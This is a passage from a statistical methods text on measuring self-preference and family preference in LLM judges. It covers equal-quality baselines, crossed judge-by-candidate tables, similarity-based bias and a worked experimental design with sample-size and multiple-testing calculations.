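Eight models clearly favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers, and three had scores close to zero. The most extreme results are unlikely to be due to chance, with 95% intervals of 0.259 to 0.350 for LongCat and −0.270 to −0.183 for Claude. These results also changed little when the team varied the matching threshold from 0 to 0.75 points.

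The reference scores were much less precise than the threshold suggests. The two reference models differed by 0.54 points on average when scoring the same answer, more than twice the 0.25 allowed within a pair. As a check, the team chose 1,000 answers that were hard to tell apart and had three experts group them by quality. For 79.8% of pairs, the experts and the reference models agreed on whether the two answers were equally good.

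Noise affects matching in the same way as it affects regression. If the judge's answers are better than a rival's by D on average, those with the same score as the rival's will still be better by about (1 − L)D, where L is the reliability of the scores. This is because an author's average quality still helps predict the quality of an answer when its score is unreliable. The reference models' scores had a rank correlation of 0.66. Treating that as the reliability of one model's scores gives a reliability of about 0.79 for the average of two. An overall advantage of 0.5 points would then leave a gap of about 0.1 points within matched pairs.

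That is probably too small to explain LongCat's result, although the estimate assumes that the two models' errors are independent. Matching on outside scores also keeps the bias measurable, unlike matching on the judge's own scores.

### What the equal-quality baseline removes

Yang and colleagues argue that subtracting the baseline removes position effects and general preferences for length or style. To see what it actually removes, consider two other models' answers, X and Y. If the team counts every ordered pair, X is the target once and Y is the target once. When the judge gives the same verdict in both orders, exactly one of these two targets wins. When its verdict reverses, neither does. The baseline is therefore

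baseline = ½ × share of third-party pairs with a consistent verdict

This holds whatever the judge likes. A judge that always prefers the longer answer and one that always prefers the shorter answer have the same baseline if they are equally consistent. (The study lists only 554 to 948 baseline pairs per judge, far fewer than a full count would give, so the team probably took a sample. The result still holds on average if the target is chosen at random.)

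What the subtraction removes is indecision. LongCat's baseline of 0.434 means that it gave consistent verdicts on about 87% of third-party pairs. If it was equally consistent on pairs with its own answers, its rivals won both orders in 0.868 − 0.741 = 12.7% of them. The bias score is then half the difference between the two double-win rates:

(0.741 − 0.127) / 2 = 0.307

Half the logarithm of their ratio gives a self term b of about 0.88, if d is zero and all pairs are alike. That would raise a 50% probability to 71%. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the same calculation gives −0.61, which would lower a 50% probability to 35%.

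A preference for a particular style can still produce a large score. For example, a judge might pick whichever answer has a bulleted list, regardless of who wrote it. When both answers have lists or neither does, it chooses by position, so its verdict reverses when the order is swapped. If its own answers always contain lists and half of the other answers do, it wins both orders against half of its rivals, so its self-win rate is 0.50. Half of the third-party pairs contain exactly one list, so its baseline is 0.25. Its bias score is therefore +0.25, higher than DeepSeek-V3.2's. If the judge never used lists itself, its score would be −0.25, lower than Claude's.

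In both cases, the judge applies the same rule to every author. The baseline can't detect this because it doesn't record the features of the judge's own answers. The negative scores may therefore mean that a model prefers a style it doesn't usually write in, rather than that it judges its own work too harshly. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the most self-critical model here, was lenient towards its own failed code in Pombal and colleagues' programming tests.

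The score's possible range also differs between judges. Kimi K2 Thinking's score of −0.102 was close to the lowest it could get, −0.108, because its baseline was 0.108 and win rates can't be negative. Llama 3.2 3B gave consistent verdicts on only about 1.4% of third-party pairs, so its near-zero score mainly reflects position bias and is weak evidence about self-preference.

Yang and colleagues told four biased judges to compare the answers on five separate dimensions before choosing a winner, and the judges' bias scores fell by 31.5% on average. A judge's score would also fall if it became less consistent, so a test of a remedy like this one needs to report reversal rates before and after the change.

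### When the reference shares the judge's tastes

Both model-based methods rely on combining several reference models to cancel out their individual biases. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested how independent such models are. Nine models from seven families classified how pairs of sentences relate, on 1,000 items that 100 people had each labelled. The effective number of independent votes among k models is

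k / (1 + (k − 1) × average correlation between their errors)

The average correlation was 0.391, so nine models were worth about 2.2 independent votes. Even when all nine agreed, they matched the human majority only 90.9% of the time. At the same correlation, the three panel models used by Chen, Wang and colleagues would be worth 1.7 votes, and the two reference models used by Yang and colleagues would be worth 1.4. The correlation may differ for open-ended answers, although Kohli found a similar result for nine models choosing between pairs of answers.

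Errors that the reference models share with the judge are a bigger problem, because they can hide self-preference. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* found that judges mark wrong answers as correct when they would make the same mistake, especially when grading models from the same provider. A panel that shares the judge's mistakes will overrate the judge's answers, so the subtraction will remove part of the bias. Both studies run this risk with Google's Gemma models, because each includes a Gemini model, also from Google, among its references. If Gemini favours Gemma's answers, Gemma's true self-preference is higher than reported.

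Shared training data could have a similar effect. Chen, Wang and colleagues trained a Llama model and a Qwen model on the same conversations. The Llama model's DBG score fell from 10.5 to 2.1 points, and the Qwen model's fell from 2.1 to 1.1. The models may have agreed more afterward about what makes a good answer. A reference model trained on the same data as the judge might agree with it for the same reason.

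Human raters are less likely to share a model's tastes, but using their ratings can create the opposite problem of overstating self-preference. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), model judges' ratings of wordiness had a correlation of 0.87 with text length, compared with 0.44 for human ratings. If models in general reward a feature that people ignore, and the judge's answers have more of it than others do, the difference will appear as self-preference in a regression that controls for human ratings. Spiliopoulou and colleagues acknowledge this risk. Adding answer length to their regression barely changed the estimates, but other features could still bias them.

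The three methods therefore fail in different circumstances:

| | Subtracting a panel's verdict | Regression on human ratings | Equal-quality pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main assumption | The judge grades about as well as the panel | The ratings contain little error | Equal scores mean equal quality, and the judge's answers have no special share of features it likes |
| Cost in the study | Three panel models judging every pair | About 97,000 human ratings | $78 to score 2,000 answers, plus about 83,000 verdicts from the judges |
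| Can report self-preference that isn't there | When a weak judge makes random mistakes | When the judge writes better answers and the ratings are noisy | When the judge likes a style that its answers happen to have |
| Can miss real self-preference | When the panel shares the judge's tastes, or a strong judge makes random mistakes | When the judge writes worse answers and the ratings are noisy | When the judge mostly follows position |

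Yang and colleagues estimate that human scoring of their 2,000 answers would have cost $5,000 to $7,500. A cheaper option is to have people rate only a sample of the answers, then measure self-preference on that sample twice, once against the human ratings and once against ratings from a panel of other models. Suppose a judge adds 0.5 points to its own answers, and 0.2 of those points come from a taste that other models share but people don't. The experimenter would measure a self-preference of 0.5 points against accurate human ratings and 0.3 against the panel's. The difference is the part of the apparent self-preference that comes from the models' shared taste.

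## Crossing several judges with several candidates

A panel of outside judges can serve as the quality reference for one judge's answers. If the models on the panel are also candidates, the experimenter can test all of them at once by having every judge rate every candidate. The results form a table with a row for each judge and a column for each candidate, and each cell holds the average support, score or rank that judge gives that candidate.

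### Two models that judge each other

In the smallest such table, model A might pick its own answers over model B's 62% of the time, while B picks its own over A's 48% of the time. B then picks A's answers 52% of the time, 10 points less often than A does. A picks B's answers 38% of the time, also 10 points less often than B does. Both gaps equal the sum of the two rates at which the models pick their own answers, minus 100%. Panickssery and colleagues point out that when this sum exceeds 100%, there must be some pairs on which both models prefer their own answers. In this example, that happens on at least 10% of pairs.

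The table doesn't show which model is biased. The two rates fix only the sum of the self terms, at 0.41, so all of these fit equally well:

| Quality gap d in A's favour | A's self term | B's self term |
|---|---|---|
| 0.08 | 0.41 | 0 |
| 0.29 | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| 0.49 | 0 | 0.41 |
| 0.80 | −0.31 | 0.72 |

Collecting more verdicts from A and B won't reveal which row is right.

Even without self-preference, the sum of the two models' rates of voting for themselves can exceed 100% if one model is both the better writer and the better judge. Suppose neither model has any self-preference and A's answer is better than B's in 70% of pairs, but A picks the better answer 90% of the time and B only 60%. A then votes for itself in 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 66% of pairs, and B votes for itself in 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 46%, so the rates add up to 112%.

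### Rows and columns

More judges help because several outside models then evaluate each answer. Awuni and colleagues used four families of open-weight models: Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5. One judge from each family compared every pair of candidate families on 194 prompts in both orders, for a total of 9,312 judgments (194 prompts × 6 pairs × 2 orders × 4 judges). No judge scored its own answers, so the experiment measures a judge's preference for its own family.

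Each comparison shares out one unit of support between two candidates, so a judge's average over the four candidates is always 0.5. Each cell of the table can then be written as

support from judge j for candidate c = 0.5 + s(c) + m(j, c)

Here s(c) is the candidate's strength, which is how far its average support from all four judges is above or below 0.5. The match term m(j, c) is the amount judge j adds to or subtracts from that average. By definition, the strengths sum to zero, and so do the match terms in each row and each column.

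The obvious way to test family f is to compare cells along its judge's row, by subtracting the judge's average support for the other three families from its support for its own. The other three strengths add up to −s(f), so

row score = [s(f) + m(f, f)] − [−s(f) − m(f, f)] / 3 = 4/3 × [s(f) + m(f, f)]

The candidate's strength is still in the result. The alternative is to stay in one column and subtract the other three judges' average support for the same family:

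column lift = [s(f) + m(f, f)] − [s(f) − m(f, f) / 3] = 4/3 × m(f, f)

The strength cancels because every judge in the column is rating the same answers. The two methods give very different results:

| Family | Support from its own judge | Support from the other judges | Row score | Column lift (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 0.620 | 0.544 | +0.160 | 0.076 (0.050 to 0.102) |
| Gemma | 0.543 | 0.459 | +0.057 | 0.084 (0.056 to 0.111) |
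| Llama | 0.542 | 0.509 | +0.056 | 0.034 (0.007 to 0.060) |
| Yi | 0.497 | 0.421 | −0.004 | 0.076 (0.050 to 0.103) |

Yi's judge lifts its own answers as much as Qwen's does, although by row score Qwen's judge appears strongly biased and Yi's appears fair. The whole panel liked Qwen's answers, and their strength of 0.063 accounts for 0.084 of Qwen's row score. Yi's answers had a strength of −0.060, which lowered its row score by 0.080.

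In a table like this, the row score contains no information from the other judges. Each row has a fixed total, so Qwen's score is 4/3 × (0.620 − 0.5), which only rescales the Qwen judge's support for its own family.

The lift averaged over the four families is 0.067 (95% interval 0.053 to 0.084). Rows and columns give the same overall average because the strengths add up to zero, so the choice between them matters only when the experimenter wants a figure for a particular family.

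The same advantage appears when a model's answers get better or worse during an experiment. Ansari and colleagues had their eight models conduct 200 simulated patient consultations, then ranked the consultations after two, four, six and eight turns. Qwen 3.5 122B's consultations ranked first after two turns and last after eight, and its self-vote rate fell from 72.6% to 29.9%. Its lift, measured down the column, fell proportionally less, from 0.62 places to 0.41.

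### How one judge's bias reaches other columns

A judge that gives extra support to its own family has to take it from the others. If Qwen's judge adds 0.09 to Qwen, it takes an average of 0.03 from each of the other three families. Yi's column then contains one low cell, and Yi's own judge looks generous by comparison even if it is impartial. With J judges who each take the extra support equally from all other candidates,

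lift of family f = its own judge's extra support + (sum of the other judges' extra support for their own families) / (J − 1)²

With two judges the divisor is 1, so both biases count in full and the table can't separate them. The divisor is 9 with four judges and 49 with eight.

Solving the four equations for Awuni and colleagues' table gives extra support of about 0.07 for Gemma, 0.06 each for Qwen and Yi, and 0.01 for Llama. Llama's column lift is statistically significant, but most of it may come from the other judges favouring their own families.

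### What happens when one judge is removed

When Awuni and colleagues removed the Qwen judge, the overall lift fell from 0.067 to 0.037. Removing any other judge raised it to between 0.071 and 0.091. The Qwen judge alone seems to have produced almost half of the effect.

Most of the drop, however, occurs because the other three judges still score Qwen, the strongest candidate. The overall lift is the average of the own-family cells minus the average of all other cells. Without its judge, Qwen has no own-family cell, and its three remaining cells raise the average of the others, which is the row problem again. With Qwen's column also removed, the three remaining judges gave their own families 0.527 on average and one another's families 0.464, a lift of 0.063. Removing any one judge along with its family's column gives a lift between about 0.06 and 0.08.

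The lift did vary with the prompts, from 0.039 on WildBench, a collection of difficult requests from real users, to 0.077 on the other two collections. The narrow interval also accounts only for chance in the choice of prompts, so it gives little information about other model families. There are only 24 ways to match four judges with four candidates, so the true matching would rank first by chance about 4% of the time. When Awuni and colleagues shuffled the family labels, they got a p-value of 0.038, compared with 0.0002 from their test based on prompts.

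### The human check

Quality might still explain the lift if each judge favored its own family's answers because they were better. Awuni and colleagues had people compare 400 pairs of answers without knowing which models wrote them. They excluded one of the three raters under rules set in advance, and the other two agreed on 266 pairs. Of these, 248 had verdicts from all four judges. In a logistic regression on those 248 pairs, the coefficient for sharing a family with the candidate was 0.370 without the human verdict and 0.382 with it.

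The design made this result almost inevitable, though the team reads it as evidence that quality doesn't explain the effect. The human verdict on a pair is the same for all four judges, and exactly one of the four shares a family with any given candidate. The verdict is therefore uncorrelated with the family match, and adding it to a linear regression would leave the family-match coefficient unchanged. In a logistic regression, adding such a variable usually moves the coefficient slightly away from zero, as happened here. Controls for answer length have the same limitation.

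A more useful test would check whether the extra support Qwen's judge gives Qwen, compared with the other judges, goes to answers that people prefer. If the extra support is mainly on pairs where human raters also chose Qwen, the judge may be better at assessing those answers. If it is just as large where the raters chose the rival, bias is more likely.

### The likelihood regression

Familiarity with a given text varies between judges, so a regression can test its effect. Awuni and colleagues measured how predictable each judge found the first 400 characters of each answer. The average log-probability per token was −0.69 for answers from the judge's own family and −1.38 for others, which correspond to typical token probabilities of 0.50 and 0.25.

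They then added the difference in predictability between the two answers to a regression that already controlled for quality, style and length. The family coefficient fell by 61%, from 0.299 to 0.116. Sharing a family raised the odds of a vote by 35% before the change and by 12% after it. The remaining effect was statistically significant (p = 0.006), and more predictable answers also got more support in their own right.

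The team rightly rejects the conclusion that familiarity causes 61% of family preference. Models in one family probably learned from similar data, which could make their text both easier for the judge to predict and closer to the kind of answer it rates highly. Predictability would then be a sign of similar preferences without causing any votes. Predictable text may also be clearer, in which case the judge is rewarding quality. Coefficients in a logistic regression can also change size when a variable unrelated to family is added, as in the human check, so the percentage fall doesn't measure a share of family preference.

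To test the cause, an experimenter would have to change how predictable an answer is while keeping its quality the same. Replacing a few words with synonyms comes close, but researchers have used that method only on judges' own answers, not on answers from related models.

### What the column comparison assumes

The column comparison removes the effect of a candidate's strength only if all judges respond to strength equally. A judge that chooses at random gives every candidate about 0.50. The other judges gave Yi 0.421, so a random Yi judge would show a lift of 0.079, slightly more than the actual 0.076. Yi's judge was about as consistent as the panel's average when the order was swapped, so it probably wasn't choosing at random, but consistency doesn't prove that its choices followed quality. Gemma's judge was by far the least consistent, and random choice would give it a lift of 0.041,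 about half of what it showed.

To check whether a judge is indecisive, the experimenter can look at how much its support varies across the candidates it isn't related to. If it varies much less than the other judges' support does, the lift needs correcting.

A judge may also favour a relative's answer because the answer is correct. If both models learned an unusual but correct method, the judge will recognise it in the relative's answer while the other judges mark it wrong. The table would count this as family preference, and only an answer key or expert raters could reveal the error. Comparing judges within a column cancels any taste they all share, but not one found only in the judge's own family, and testing can't settle whether that taste should count as bias.

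The other judges aren't neutral either, because models tend to make the same mistakes, and these shared errors can hide part of a lift. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, against 33% by chance. Being from the same company raised that rate by only about 2 percentage points. In Kohli's panel, all nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item.

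Column comparisons don't always find family preference. *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) had three large judges compare texts by smaller models from the same three families. Relative to the other judges, the Gemma and Llama judges favoured their own families by 3.80% and 2.63%, but the Qwen judge disfavoured its own by 2.78%. *Re-Search* (2026) had models play a questioning game, and each of three judges rated its own family 0.17 to 0.33 points higher than the other judges did, even though one of them, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, ranked its own family last.

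### When judges give scores

Votes and ranks have a fixed total, so a judge can't favor every candidate. Scores don't, so a strict judge will give low scores across its whole row. Ansari and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Terra ranked its own medical answers 2.22 places higher than the other judges did, yet scored them 0.75 points lower on a five-point scale. Comparing scores within a column mixes any preference Terra has for its own answers with its general strictness.

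The remedy is to remove both averages:

match term = cell − row average − column average + overall average

With only two judges, it is easier to measure strictness on candidates related to neither of them. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026), two judges scored descriptions produced with four models:

| Candidate | Score from the GPT judge | Score from the Gemini judge | Gemini judge minus GPT judge |
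|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.48 | 0.58 | +0.10 |
| Claude | 0.59 | 0.68 | +0.09 |
| Gemini | 0.60 | 0.67 | +0.07 |
| Qwen | 0.28 | 0.27 | −0.01 |

The Gemini judge scored Claude and Qwen 0.04 higher on average than the GPT judge did, and this general difference accounts for part of the GPT judge's apparent modesty and the Gemini judge's apparent favouritism. The GPT judge scored GPT's descriptions 0.10 lower than the Gemini judge did, and the Gemini judge scored its own model's descriptions 0.07 higher than the GPT judge did. Allowing for the general difference leaves −0.06 for GPT and +0.03 for Gemini. Neither is large, and on the paper's accuracy measure both judges scored their own model slightly higher than the other judge did. Even with neutral candidates, two judges are not enough to explain the −0.06, which could mean that the GPT judge underrates GPT or that the Gemini judge overrates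 it.

### Separating self-preference from family preference

When a table contains two models from each family, each answer is judged by its author, the other model in the author's family and several unrelated models. The experimenter can compare the related model's judgments with those of the unrelated models, excluding the author's own.

Ansari and colleagues didn't report this comparison. Their family lift of 1.27 places includes the author's own ranking, so it mixes the two preferences. Combining it with their self-preference figure of 1.22 nevertheless gives a rough answer. Let S be the author's lift over the six unrelated judges and R the related judge's lift over the same six. The family figure averages the two, and the self-preference figure compares the author with seven judges, one of whom is the relative:

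- (S + R) / 2 = 1.27
- S − R / 7 = 1.22

The solution is S = 1.39 and R = 1.16. If both published figures are plain averages, a judge raised its relative's answers almost as much as its own. Most of what the study measured as self-preference would then be a preference for a family's way of answering medical questions, whether in style, knowledge or shared mistakes. The 1.22 figure would also slightly understate the gap between a judge and unrelated judges, because the comparison group includes the relative.

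### Family preference in rubric scoring

Pombal and colleagues measured family preference by reusing their ratio of wrongly passed requirements, with other models from the judge's family in place of the judge itself. A ratio of 1 again means no preference.

| Judge | Programming tests | Instructions | Medical conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 11.91 | 1.16 | 1.37 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 8.95 | 1.50 | 1.10 |
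| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.62 | 1.10 | 0.89 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.20 | 1.11 | 0.72 |
| Qwen3 235B | 1.18 | 1.18 | 1.06 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.04 | 1.03 | 1.10 |

Most judges were more lenient towards their relatives on programming, even though a test either passes or fails. But the leniency ratios compare how one judge treats different models (a row comparison), so they also reflect how hard each model's failures are to spot. About 65% of GPT-5's failed tests came from programs that the judges as a group found hard to assess, compared with 19% of Gemma 3 4B's. This inflates the ratio for any judge whose relatives program well.

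For the medical conversations, Pombal and colleagues also published a full table of 12 judges and 12 candidates. It shows how far each judge's score for a candidate was above or below a reference score, on a 100-point scale, after subtracting the judge's average error. They see a family effect among the Gemma judges, which overrated Gemma 3 4B in particular. Gemma 3 12B overrated it by 3.1 points and Gemma 3 27B by 4.4. But judges from other families overrated it by similar amounts: Qwen3 30B by 4.9 points, Qwen3 4B by 4.1 and both Llama judges by more than 3. Only Gemma 3 4B's score for itself stands out, at 10.9 points too high.

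The measured bias toward GPT-5's answers depends on which judges serve as the comparison. GPT-5 overrated its own answers by 4.6 points, while GPT-OSS-120B, its only relative in the study, underrated them by 2.0. The ten unrelated judges underrated them by 4.8 on average, so GPT-OSS-120B seems to favour GPT-5 by 2.8 points. But several of those ten are small models that miss much of what makes a strong answer good. The three unrelated judges that agreed best with the reference underrated GPT-5 by only 0.6 points, and compared with them GPT-OSS-120B looks 1.4 points too harsh. GPT-5 favours itself in both comparisons, by 9.4 points relative to all ten unrelated judges and by 5.2 relative to the best three.

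The reference, a majority vote of five judges with one from each family, raises a similar problem because each family helped set the standard it was judged against. When the team removed the judge's own family from the vote, GPT-OSS-120B's self-preference ratio rose from 1.00 to 1.26 and GPT-5's from 1.54 to 1.67. The ratios of the other ten judges hardly changed.

### Similarity beyond the family name

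A shared developer is only a rough sign that two models think alike. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, replaced it with a measure of how often two models give the same answers, including the same wrong ones:

similarity = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

The level of agreement expected by chance depends on the models' accuracy. Two independent models that are each right half the time on questions with ten options would agree on 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 / 9 = 28% of them. If they actually agree on 60%, their similarity is (0.60 − 0.28) / 0.72 = 0.44. The full measure uses the probabilities the models give to each option.

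The team had nine judges mark free-text answers from a set of 39 models to 8,707 hard questions, without an answer key. They calculated how similar each judge was to each model separately, from multiple-choice versions of the same questions. Judges gave higher marks to models that were more similar to them, with an average correlation of 0.84. Much of this reflects accuracy, since good models tend to agree with good judges, but the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65 after the team controlled for accuracy. Qwen2.5 72B, for example, marked 71% of Qwen2.5 7B's answers as correct and 67% of Llama 3.1 70B's, although the Llama model scored 51% on the multiple-choice version and Qwen2.5 7B scored 41%.

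Accuracy on multiple-choice questions is an imperfect control for accuracy in free text, so some of the remaining correlation may still reflect quality. The most likely explanation for the rest is that a judge accepts a wrong answer when it would have made the same mistake. Awuni and colleagues found no link between a judge's support and how similar the texts were in general style and meaning. This is consistent with that explanation, but their result comes from open-ended prompts, where mistakes are harder to define. A crossed experiment could measure both shared mistakes and general textual similarity for every pair of judge and candidate, then test whether sharing a developer still matters.

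## Sample size, checks and a complete worked design

A single experiment can combine most of the controls described so far. Suppose a team wants to know whether four models, each from a different developer, can grade answers to everyday questions fairly when some of the answers are their own. The team first makes this measurable by asking how much more often, in a blind comparison, a judge picks its own answer than unrelated judges pick that answer over the same rival.

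The team also decides how large a difference would matter, here 5 percentage points. For scale, Awuni and colleagues found a median gap of 1.09 points between adjacent models in the top ten of the AlpacaEval leaderboard. The two percentages measure different things, but a 5-point bias could plausibly move a model several places.

### Models, prompts and answers

The four judges also write answers. Six models from six other developers supply rival answers but never judge. Every comparison pairs one judge's answer with one rival's, so the other three judges wrote neither. This pairing also keeps each judge's bias out of the estimates for the others ("Crossing several judges with several candidates"). With only one model per developer, the design can't measure family preference.

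The rivals should be about as good as the judges, because otherwise random mistakes can look like self-preference. The team can use a pilot on 100 separate prompts to check this and to settle the wording of the judging prompt.

Each model then answers each prompt once at its normal settings. The team removes self-introductions and freezes the answers so that every judge sees the same text. It should also look for answers that hit a length limit. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, capped answers at 2,048 tokens, which cut off some of the longer ones. The agreement between judges' rankings was sensitive to the truncated answers.

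### How many prompts

For each prompt, the team calculates the author's support for its own answer minus the average support from the three outside judges. Suppose the author picks its own answer in both orders, which gives a support of 1, and the outside judges' supports are 1, 0.5 and 0, which average 0.5. The difference is then 1 − 0.5 = 0.5.

The number of prompts depends on how much this difference varies between prompts. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a general formula, which in this case reduces to

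n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × SD² / δ²

Here SD is the standard deviation of the per-prompt difference and δ is the smallest effect worth detecting. The 1.96 comes from testing at the 5% level, and the 0.84 from requiring 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting an effect of size δ if it exists. With an SD of 0.35 and a δ of 0.05, n = 7.84 × 0.1225 / 0.0025, or about 384 prompts. Other values give:

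| SD of the per-prompt difference | 3 points | 5 points | 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 544 | 196 | 49 |
| 0.35 | 1,067 | 384 | 96 |
| 0.45 | 1,764 | 635 | 159 |

Halving the effect the study aims to detect quadruples the number of prompts it needs. The SD has to come from the pilot, and an estimate from 100 prompts is uncertain by about 7%, which makes the sample size uncertain by about 14%.

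In a study of harmful self-preference, n is the number of questions that the judge gets wrong and the rival gets right. If the judge fails 10% of questions and the rival solves 60% of those, the study needs 6,400 questions to yield 384 usable cases. It also needs stand-in answers ("Comparing the judge's wrong answers with another model's wrong answers").

### Why six rivals are not six times the data

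The team could compare each of the judge's answers with all six rivals, but the six results would be related. If a judge is especially fond of its answer to one prompt, it will tend to pick that answer over every rival. With a correlation of 0.3 between results on the same prompt, six comparisons are worth

6 / (1 + 5 × 0.3) = 2.4

independent ones. Kohli used the same formula to count the effective votes in a panel of judges.

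Suppose the SD of 0.35 applies to an average over six rivals. The SD for a single rival is then 0.35 × √2.4 = 0.54, and the team can compare designs that would all detect 5 points. Each rival requires 32 verdicts per prompt (4 judges' answers × 2 orders × 4 judges).

| Rivals per prompt | Worth this many independent comparisons | Prompts needed | Verdicts needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 922 | 29,500 |
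| 2 | 1.5 | 599 | 38,300 |
| 3 | 1.9 | 492 | 47,200 |
| 6 | 2.4 | 384 | 73,700 |

One rival per prompt needs the fewest verdicts but the most prompts. Two is a reasonable compromise when good prompts are hard to find.

These numbers are for a single test, but the team will run four, one per judge. The correction explained below can require a result to pass at the 1.25% level, which replaces 1.96 with 2.50 and raises the required number of prompts from 599 to 853. The team chooses 900 so that it can discard about 5% of them and still have enough.

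### The complete design

1. Assign two of the six rivals to each of the 900 prompts. There are 15 possible pairs of rivals, so each pair gets 60 prompts and each rival appears on 300.
2. Generate, clean and freeze six answers per prompt, four from the judges and two from the rivals, for 5,400 answers in all.
3. List every call in advance, with each comparison in both orders ("Controlling the order in which answers are shown"). Shuffle the list, so that a change in a model's service partway through doesn't affect one condition more than another.
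4. Make each call in a new conversation. The judge replies "A", "B" or "tie" in a fixed format.
5. On 300 prompts, show each author its own answer and one rival's again, first with "you wrote this" on its own answer and then with the labels swapped ("Telling the judge who wrote the answer").
6. Run the checks, then compare the author's verdicts with the outsiders' verdicts on the same answers.

| Part | Calculation | Calls |
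|---|---|---|
| Blind comparisons | 900 prompts × 4 own answers × 2 rivals × 2 orders × 4 judges | 57,600 |
| Labelled comparisons | 300 prompts × 4 authors × 2 labellings × 2 orders | 4,800 |
| Identical texts | 300 texts × 4 judges | 1,200 |
| Two samples from the same model | 300 prompts × 4 judges × 2 orders | 2,400 |
| Obvious winners | 100 pairs × 2 orders × 4 judges | 800 |
| Repeated runs | 100 prompts × 4 authors × 2 orders × 4 extra runs | 3,200 |
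| Total | | 70,000 |

At roughly 1,000 tokens per call, the judges would read about 70 million tokens. The check on two samples also requires 1,200 extra answers.

Allowing ties makes the verdicts more informative. Zhang and colleagues prove that forced choices can't show how often a judge sees no difference. A judge that splits 60–40 could prefer the first model's answers 60% of the time and the second's 40%, or it could prefer the first model's 20% of the time and pick at random on the other 80%.

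### Analysing the verdicts

Suppose one judge supports its own answers 58% of the time and the outsiders support them 51% of the time. The 7-point difference corresponds to a self term b of about 0.28. With two rivals per prompt, the SD is about 0.44, so the standard error is 0.44 / √900, or 1.5 points. The 95% interval runs from about 4 to 10 points.

The team can check this interval by resampling whole prompts. It draws 900 prompts at random with replacement, so some appear several times and others not at all. The team keeps all the verdicts for each drawn prompt, covering both rivals, both orders and all four judges. It then recalculates the difference, repeats the process 2,000 times and takes the middle 95% of the results.

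Resampling individual verdicts instead would treat related results as independent. With six rivals per prompt and a correlation of 0.3 between comparisons on the same prompt, this would make the standard error too small by a factor of √2.5, or 1.6. Miller found a factor of about three on a reading-comprehension test with many questions per passage. Resampling is less reliable in small studies, and *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) advises against it below 100 items. Resampling prompts also measures only the uncertainty that comes from the choice of prompts. To see whether one rival produces the result, the team should recalculate it with each rival left out in turn.

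The outsiders' verdicts are still only a stand-in for quality. Arawjo recommends correcting model verdicts with a smaller set of human ones, a method called prediction-powered inference. In its simplest form,

corrected support = outsiders' support on all pairs + (human support − outsiders' support on the rated pairs)

If people favored the judge's answers on 56% of the rated pairs and outsiders did on 52%, the correction would be 4 points. Adding it to the 51% figure would give 55% and reduce the judge's excess from 7 points to 3. The correction is very uncertain when the human sample is small. If the difference between human and outside verdicts on a pair has an SD of 0.5, 200 rated pairs give the correction a standard error of 3.5 points. Reducing that to 1.8 points takes 800 pairs for each judge.

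### Correcting for several judges

If none of the four judges has any self-preference, the chance that at least one shows a significant result at the 5% level is about 19%, assuming the tests are independent. With 20 judges it is 64%. Holm's method limits this risk. The team sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares them in turn with 0.05 / 4, 0.05 / 3, 0.05 / 2 and 0.05, stopping at the first one that exceeds its limit. With p-values of 0.004, 0.015, 0.03 and 0.20, the first two are significant (limits 0.0125 and 0.0167) and the third is not (limit 0.025). Without the correction, the third would also have been significant.

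Awuni and colleagues used the Benjamini–Hochberg method, which limits the expected share of false findings among the positive results. This method is less strict and suits a broad search across many judges. The software library *evalci* (2026) offers both methods and applies them to every comparison, including those a researcher might prefer to omit. Yang and colleagues required two of three tests to agree for each of their 20 judges. This rule adds little protection against false findings, because all three tests use the same verdicts and will often be wrong together.

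### Identical texts and repeated samples

For some checks, the right result is known in advance. The simplest is to put the same text in both slots, which should produce a tie. In *LLM Judges Have Dark Current*, Usami, Hara and colleagues (2026) call any preference between identical texts "dark current", after the current a light sensor produces in the dark. They gave two Qwen judges 102 duplicated answers under each of two sets of instructions, and neither judge ever picked a winner. With no failures in n trials, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3 / n, which is 2.9% for 102 texts and 1% for the 300 in this design. GPT-OSS-120B later picked a winner on two of the 102 under one set of instructions, which put its upper limit at 6.0%, above the 5% the team had set as acceptable.

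A judge that always declares a tie would pass this check, so a judge can pass and still be of little use. When Usami and colleagues told judges to pick a winner only if the difference was material, Qwen2.5 32B still passed the check with identical texts. But on pairs with a known better answer, its ties rose from 1 to 67 out of 204 verdicts, and its correct choices fell from 168 to 120.

The check also does not rule out position bias. Llama 3.1 8B declared a tie on all 40 pairs of identical ordinary texts, but when two answers met the same requirements in different words, it picked the same slot in both orders for 58 of 60 pairs. Empty answers need a separate count, because the model picked a winner on all 80 pairs of empty or blank texts. Adding these to the 40 ordinary pairs would have given a misleading failure rate of 67%.

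Two different answers from the same model make a better test of position bias. The judge compares its own frozen answer with a second answer it wrote to the same prompt. Both answers are its own and equally good on average, so each set should win about half the time. A win rate clearly different from 50% suggests an error in the procedure, such as a different length limit for the second set. The reversal rate on these pairs also measures how much order matters when neither answer has an advantage.

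### Obvious winners and unreadable verdicts

Yang and colleagues' competence test has a pass mark of 80% on 100 pairs. It screens out judges that can't grade at all, but it is imprecise near the pass mark. A judge with a true accuracy of 75% would pass about 15% of the time, and one with a true accuracy of 80% would fail nearly half the time. The pairs should come from models other than the judge, and each pair should be shown in both orders so that a judge that always picks the first answer scores 50%.

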